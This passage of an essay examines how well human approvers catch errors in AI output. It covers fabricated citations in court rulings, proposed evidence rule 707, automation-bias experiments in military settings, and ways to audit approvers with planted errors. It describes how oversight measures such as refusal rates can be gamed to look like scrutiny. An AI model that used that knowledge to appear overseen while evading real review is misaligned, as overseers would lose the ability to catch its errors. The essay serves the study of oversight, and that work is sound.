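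These mistakes are more dangerous in a court order than in a lawyer's brief. An opponent or a judge can catch a false citation in a brief before it affects anyone, but an order can take effect immediately. In both cases the lawyers noticed the errors after the ruling. Someone without a lawyer might have missed them or assumed that the judge knew better.

Rule 11 doesn't apply to judges. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bill Targets Judges Who Use Fabricated Legal Sources* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in November, under which a state judge who "knowingly or recklessly" relies on significant fabricated authority could face discipline. The piece also cites a Reuters count of at least three American judges who have acknowledged AI fabrications in their rulings. The bill would hold judges to a lower standard than Rule 11 sets for lawyers, because it would not cover a judge who was merely careless.

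Wingate's own remedy was more practical. He told Grassley that a second clerk would review every draft and that staff would attach printed copies of all the cases cited, which they can't do for a case that doesn't exist.

### Machine output without an expert

AI can also supply evidence directly. According to a forthcoming article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, no American rule squarely prevents a police officer from telling a jury that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty (Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026).

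If a human expert gave a conclusion like that, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would require the side offering it to show the judge that it would probably help the jury, rested on sufficient facts, and came from reliable methods reliably applied. The same test covers an expert who uses AI. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts these rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that Rule 702 doesn't clearly cover an ordinary witness who ran the program. His example is someone who "pressed the button" on a face-recognition system and has no idea how it works.

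Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify in writing, instead of testifying, that an electronic system produced a record and that the system gives accurate results. A technician then doesn't have to come to court to confirm that a phone company's computer made a call log. But the certificate only establishes that the record is authentic, and the standard for that is low. A certified printout from a face-recognition program is good evidence that the program identified the defendant, but not that he is the man in the picture. The other side can still object that the output is unreliable.

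Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would close the gap by covering "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. In the first version, given in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, this evidence would have to meet Rule 702's standard for expert testimony if that rule would apply to a human witness giving the same evidence. That version exempted the output of basic scientific instruments. The judge would in effect approve the evidence by deciding whether it was reliable enough for a jury to hear.

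The committee received more than 70 written comments by February 2026. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* supported the rule because AI output often works like expert testimony, and parties could otherwise use software to avoid the checks on experts. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that favours free markets, objected that "machine-generated" would literally cover any computer printout. It also argued that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence, which could happen if parties treated the rule as permission to offer AI output without paying for an expert.

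Other commenters wanted to wait because they saw no problem yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that the problem already exists, especially in criminal cases. Their argument is better, because a shortage of reported disputes is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. A defendant can challenge AI evidence only if he knows about it, and police have often failed to disclose face-recognition matches.

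In May 2026 the committee produced a new draft that addresses several of these objections. It covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machines and requires advance notice to the other side. An expert must ordinarily explain how the system reliably produced the result, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The draft also advises judges to ask whether the training data represent the people involved in the case and whether anyone independent of the developer has tested the system. A defence lawyer could use both questions to challenge a face-recognition match.

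Bellin would instead use the hearsay rule, which generally keeps out statements made outside court. The committee doubts that this would work, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine whoever made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine a program. The committee's draft suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

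Proposed Rule 707 has stalled. In May, the committee decided to consult technical experts before asking for more public comments. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that the rule was more than three years from taking effect. At the hearing on 15 October, the panellists struggled to distinguish AI from ordinary software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). The draft defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, which could include a satnav estimating an arrival time. By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project, according to *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026).

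### Why signatures have not stopped false filings

The number of known filings with invented cases shows that signatures often fail to prevent them, even when the signer knows the risks. It doesn't prove that signatures are useless, because the number has risen partly as more lawyers use AI, and nobody knows how many lawyers have found an invented case because having to sign made them check. In *AI Made It Up. The Lawyer Signed His Name*, Goble describes a Delaware lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. A judge fined the lawyer $2,500 in November 2026 for a brief with invented quotations, although the firm already required an experienced lawyer to check AI output.

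Small fines give lawyers little reason to spend hours checking citations. Suppose a brief cites 60 cases and each takes five minutes to check, for a total of five hours, worth $1,500 at $300 an hour. If the lawyer thinks there is a 5% chance of being caught with an invented case, a $2,500 fine has an expected cost of only $125. A suspension that cost her $100,000 in income would have an expected cost of $5,000, which should persuade her to check.

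Bigger penalties still wouldn't deter someone who sees no risk. LoDuca trusted a colleague, and the lawyer in *Flycatcher* trusted three rounds of AI review, so each could sign believing the filing had already been checked.

Courts can do more by requiring particular checks. From January 2027, signing a filing in the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Denver, will certify that a human has independently verified that its sources exist, that the citations and quotations are accurate, and that each source supports the point made. Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026) explains that the rule applies whether or not the filer used AI, so nobody can avoid it by denying that they used it. If a filer breaks the rule, the court can disregard the affected argument or dismiss the appeal.

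A lawyer can still make this promise without keeping it. The National Law Review's *The Tenth Circuit Should Adopt Its AI Verification Rule, With Clearer Standards* (2026) supported the proposal but called its effect "unproven". As an example of why people must read their sources, it noted that when another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, declined to adopt a similar rule in 2024, its notice cited a bankruptcy provision instead of the one on lawyers' discipline. There is no evidence that AI caused the mistake.

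A firmer rule would build part of the check into the court's filing system, which could look up each citation in a legal database and reject any it couldn't find. A clerk could override the rejection for genuine but obscure sources. The lookup would catch nearly every invented case at little cost, and it wouldn't depend on a language model's judgment as another round of AI review would. A person would still have to read the real cases, because AI can also cite a genuine case for a false statement of law.

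Police reports are harder to check, because no database records what happened at a traffic stop. The nearest equivalent is the body-camera video. Checking every report against the video would take much of the time Draft One is meant to save, but supervisors could check a random sample. A 5% sample of the 3,000 reports from Palm Beach County would be 150 reports. At half an hour each, that would take 75 hours over four months.

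Such a sample would be much more useful if the department kept the AI's first drafts. A supervisor with only the final report can count the errors that remain, but not the ones the officer fixed. Suppose the 150 first drafts contain 40 errors and 25 of them remain in the signed reports. The officers then missed 62.5% of the AI's mistakes (25 ÷ 40), and the department could stop relying on their signatures as evidence that the reports are accurate.

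## Experiments on whether human approvers catch a machine's mistakes

Experiments can also measure how often people miss a machine's mistakes, by giving participants wrong advice from a machine and counting how often they switch from their own answer to the machine's. The results range from under a tenth of cases to more than half, probably in part because some participants could check the advice against a picture, while others had only their memory.

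### Friend or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; final journal version 2024) reports the largest of these experiments, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's. In each of ten rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to classify an aircraft with some of its features hidden. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation, supposedly from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could keep their answer or change it. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

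People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a modest background in AI and fell to 16% among those with the most extensive background. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

A changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because half the advice was correct. On this measure, someone who ignored all the advice would look the same as someone who carefully rejected the bad half and was already right the rest of the time. Participants also had good reason to want help, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, hardly better than guessing. The task is much more like a junior operator's quick identification of an aircraft than a commander's approval of a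 strike, which involves reading a file and deciding whether to attack at all.

### Random advice about a missile strike

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission in which the evidence was hard to check. The participants were 135 people in a laboratory and another 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they answered, a robot agreed or disagreed at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

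When the robot disagreed, people reversed their judgment 58.3% of the time in the laboratory and 67.3% online. In the laboratory, 72.1% of first judgments were correct, but accuracy fell to 53.8% in the rounds where the robot disagreed.

Holbrook and colleagues don't report how often people abandoned correct first judgments, but their figures allow an estimate. Of 100 laboratory judgments that the robot contradicted, about 72 would have been correct. If people abandoned 38 of those and corrected 20 of the 28 wrong ones, they would have made 58 reversals and ended with 54 correct answers, which matches the results. So they probably abandoned just over half of their correct judgments (38 ÷ 72). The same calculation gives about 70% for the online group, but that estimate is less reliable because it fits poorly with the finding that people were more reluctant to give up a correct answer than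 a wrong one.

The participants had understandable reasons to defer to the robot. They were unsure of their own memory, didn't know that its advice was random, and rated its ability above their own. But they still usually gave way even though the robot had told them it could make mistakes. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures for detecting threats. The closest parallel is an approver who glimpsed a video feed and can't replay it.

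### Military cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age from the earlier survey who had also attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 8.3% of cases and civilians in 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in testing, while civilians barely distinguished between the two.

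The 8.3% understates how many of a machine's mistakes a cadet would miss, because it excludes cases where the cadet had already made the same mistake. Cadets were right 77% of the time in practice rounds. If they did equally well in the experiment, the wrong advice would have confirmed their own error in another 23% of cases, and they would have accepted nearly a third of the AI's mistakes.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. The advice was correct in only about half the trials, so this figure would mean that people rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. It probably includes people who already had the right answer and had nothing to change, so it is poor evidence that people distrusted the AI.

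People with military experience can still be swayed by advice on harder questions. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US cadets work with an assistant for three months in a command-and-control simulation. The assistant was a robot for 41 of them and a human for 21. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 48% changed their choice, with almost the same share for robot and human advice. When the assistant then recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice did so again.

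This dilemma has no correct answer, so the study can't show whether cadets catch errors. The study also had no group that answered the question twice without advice, and some people might have changed their minds anyway. But the results suggest that an approver should see the arguments for and against a strike together, because otherwise the latest recommendation may have too much influence.

### The Air Force's DASH trials

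Trained officers have taken part in the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of trials in Las Vegas that began in 2025. In the third trial, American, Canadian and British operators worked with seven software teams on battle plans. According to *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, an article from the US military's media service, DVIDS, people took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48% of their options were viable. The software took under a minute, and 97% of the best system's plans were viable.

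The comparison favours the machines, because it sets the best system against the people's overall performance. More importantly, it measures the quality of the plans, not whether an officer would have noticed the 3% that were unsound. In an earlier trial, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. In one case, only 70% of the recommendations were valid, though a single adjustment would have raised this above 90%. At 70%, a program that produced 6,000 solutions would leave its operators 1,800 invalid ones to catch. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reported a more cautious view of the trial, that a person still has to decide whether a recommendation is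 right.

The Air Force has continued the trials in 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reported faster decisions in a related experiment. In a later DASH trial, researchers collected data on operators' workload, according to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. These trials would be a good place to test whether approvers catch mistakes, since they already include the officers, the software and the time pressure. The Air Force would only have to add some plans it knew were wrong and count how many the officers accepted.

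### Thirty seconds and two advisers

Many approvers will use several AI tools at once and learn the results only later. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval battle game. Their 26 participants, all video-game players, divided five aircraft between attack and defence. Once a minute, one AI adviser recommended how many to send to attack and another recommended how many to use for defence. Participants had 30 seconds to decide, and saw their final score only when the game ended, after up to seven minutes.

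The defence adviser tended to send aircraft too early and in groups, although sending them later and one by one scored better. After a bad game, many participants realised that something was wrong but blamed the wrong part of the plan. They kept the same defence and delayed their attack, which made much less difference to the score.

The sample is small, and because everyone had the same 30 seconds, the experiment can't show the effect of time pressure. It did find that bad results alone don't teach people which adviser to distrust. An officer who learns that a strike killed civilians may become warier of the imagery software when the fault was in the casualty estimate. To correct the right habit, the officer needs an investigation that traces the error to its source.

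### When the pair does worse than one of them alone

The robot's advice in the drone experiment was random, so the participants would have done better without it. In the laboratory, they were right about 72% of the time alone and about 63% of the time with its advice (the average of 72.1% when it agreed with them and 53.8% when it disagreed).

Such losses also happen with competent software. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better.

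Suppose software classifies 90 out of 100 vehicles correctly. An approver overrules it 15 times, correcting five mistakes and introducing ten new ones. Together they get 85 right, so the approver has made the results less accurate, though not necessarily more dangerous. If the five corrections spare ambulances that the software had marked as targets, and the ten new errors spare enemy trucks, most people would prefer the results with the approver. Experiments that score only accuracy count both kinds of error equally, but approval rules for strikes exist mainly because attacking an ambulance is worse than sparing an enemy truck.

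### Training

The West Point results are the best recent evidence for training, but they don't prove that it works, because people weren't randomly assigned to be cadets or civilians. The cadets were also much better at the task (civilians scored only 52% during practice), and they took the test three years after the civilians, when AI tools were more familiar. The statistical adjustment accounts for some of these differences but may miss others, such as how much the cadets wanted to do well.

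An older study, *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000), tested whether training reduced students' mistakes in a simulated cockpit. Training on automation bias made them less likely to follow the system's wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss a problem that the system had failed to flag. Officials say that some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab, and that is the kind of mistake the training didn't reduce.

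An afternoon's introduction to AI could do harm if a little knowledge makes people rely on it more, as the survey of 9,000 people suggests it might. But the survey compared different people, so it can't show how a course would change one person's behavior. Training would probably help more if it used real mistakes by the particular system, with the evidence that revealed each one.

### Explanations from the system

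An explanation gives an approver something to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023), people solved mazes with AI help, and explanations reduced over-reliance when checking them took much less effort than solving the maze.

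That suggests judging an explanation by whether it gives the approver something to check. An officer who reads "This is a barracks, according to an image from March 2019" can see that the image is years old, whereas "This is a barracks, 94% confidence" gives the officer nothing to examine. Kahn and colleagues, citing other research, likewise conclude that the best designs encourage people to verify the output independently, while simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

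### Judging before seeing the answer

In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (2024), Agudo and colleagues asked people to judge defendants in fictional criminal cases with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy, particularly when they saw it before making their own judgment. Holbrook and colleagues cite another experiment, on planning healthy meals, in which measures that made people think more analytically reduced over-reliance on AI.

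But the people in the drone experiment also judged first, and they still deferred to the machine most of the time. Those who deferred had been less confident at the start, averaging 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept their own judgment. So judging first works best when the approver has enough evidence to form a confident view. It also takes longer, because the approver has to examine the case before seeing the software's answer.

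Having approvers record their own judgment before they see the software's answer is useful even when it doesn't change the decision. If the system stores an approver's first and final answers, a manager can see how often they change a correct judgment to a wrong one. Under a strict rule, an officer who first judged a building to be civilian and then changed their mind after seeing the software's answer would need to point to new evidence before approving a strike.

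### A second reviewer

The best evidence that a second reviewer helps comes from medicine. Taylor and Potts (2008) reviewed studies of breast screening and found that two people reading each mammogram detected more cancers than one. Both readers have the image itself, which contains enough detail for one to see what the other missed.

In the simulated cockpit, by contrast, two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to follow a wrong instruction and to overlook a problem that the system hadn't flagged. This casts doubt on rules such as the EU's two-person check on face-recognition matches, if both people start from the software's answer.

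Two other findings suggest how to choose and use a second reviewer. Human advice swayed the cadets in the soldiers-and-civilians dilemma about as much as a robot's did, so the second reviewer should decide without knowing the first reviewer's view. People who have worked with a biased AI may also keep making its mistakes after it is taken away, as participants did in one experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. A second reviewer who has used the same software for a year may therefore make the same mistakes as the software, even without seeing its answer. Someone from another unit, with a different source of evidence, would be a better choice.

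### Green's argument against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks results like these undermine the whole approach. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He argues that the policies also do harm, because they let an agency defend a flawed system by pointing to the person who approves its output, and they shift blame from the officials who bought the system to the employee who approved the output. Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that people can oversee it, before they put it into use. The public should then be able to review that justification.

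Defenders of approval rules can reply that the rules have purposes besides catching software errors. Requiring approval assigns responsibility, since investigators know whom to question. It also deters misuse, because a commander who wants an unlawful strike must find an officer willing to sign for it. None of these experiments tests deterrence, because their participants dealt with machine errors rather than superiors with bad intentions, and none of them risked a court martial.

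The reply is convincing about deliberate abuse but weaker about honest mistakes, because responsibility improves a decision only if the person could have made a better one. One officer described having 20 seconds to approve a target in Gaza. Someone with that little time can be careful and still have no way to find the error. Kahn and colleagues argue that even well-trained people will go wrong if they are ordered to trust an algorithm more than it deserves. An agency therefore has good reasons to keep named approvers, but Green is right that it shouldn't count them as a safeguard against faulty software until it has tested whether they catch the errors.

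### How an organisation can test its approvers

Tests of military software often leave out the people who supervise it. Richard and colleagues, who reviewed 240 testing practices, warn that an operator's presence doesn't guarantee oversight. They leave assessing supervision to later research because it requires experiments with human participants.

Finance offers one model. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose that banks make specific claims about their AI agents that an assessor can prove false. For example, a bank may claim that a person approves every important action. The claim fails if the approval logs show "reflexive acceptance". To apply that test, an assessor needs several measures, because an approver can look good on any one of them:

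| Measure | Warning sign | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per approval | Most approvals take less time than reading the file | Someone may leave the file open and do other work |
| Refusal rate | It doesn't rise when the software gets worse | A few random refusals look like scrutiny |
| Edit rate | Officers change wording but never facts | Good drafts need few edits |
| Recorded reasons | The same sentence appears in hundreds of cases | Software can write a different reason for each |
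| Planted errors caught | Approvers miss most of them | The planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |

As with surveillance warrants, a low refusal rate can go with careful or careless review, and even with none at all. Here are three approvers who each handle 1,000 proposals and approve 99% of them:

| | Reads every file | Reads nothing, refuses ten at random | Catches only obvious errors |
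|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals received | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong proposals refused | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Sound proposals refused | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Approval rate | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Wrong proposals approved | 1 | 10 | 90 |

The approver who catches only obvious errors never refuses a sound proposal, so a manager who checked only the refusals would rate that person the best of the three. To compare them fairly, the manager would need to know how many proposals were wrong, which nobody knows in ordinary work.

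Planted errors solve this problem, and airports already use them. Their software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. For targeting, a separate team could write proposals with realistic faults, such as an old image or coordinates for the building next door. Absurd faults, like Draft One's squirrels, would be too easy to spot. If the approver accepts a planted proposal, the system must block it before anyone can act on it. This block should work even if the network fails, and the team should test it before planting anything.

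If each of these approvers received 20 planted errors, the one who reads every file would catch about 18, the one who refuses at random would probably catch none, and the one who catches only obvious errors would catch about two. Twenty errors are enough to tell the careful approver from the others, but too few to measure an approver's catch rate precisely. Even with 50 planted errors, an approver who caught 45 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 78% to 97%. The organisation should also count how many sound proposals each approver refuses, because otherwise an approver could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

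Planted errors may also keep approvers alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. But checking planted proposals takes time away from real ones, and a warship's crew with 32 seconds to decide has none to spare. Such crews should be tested in exercises instead, with the same displays and time limits.
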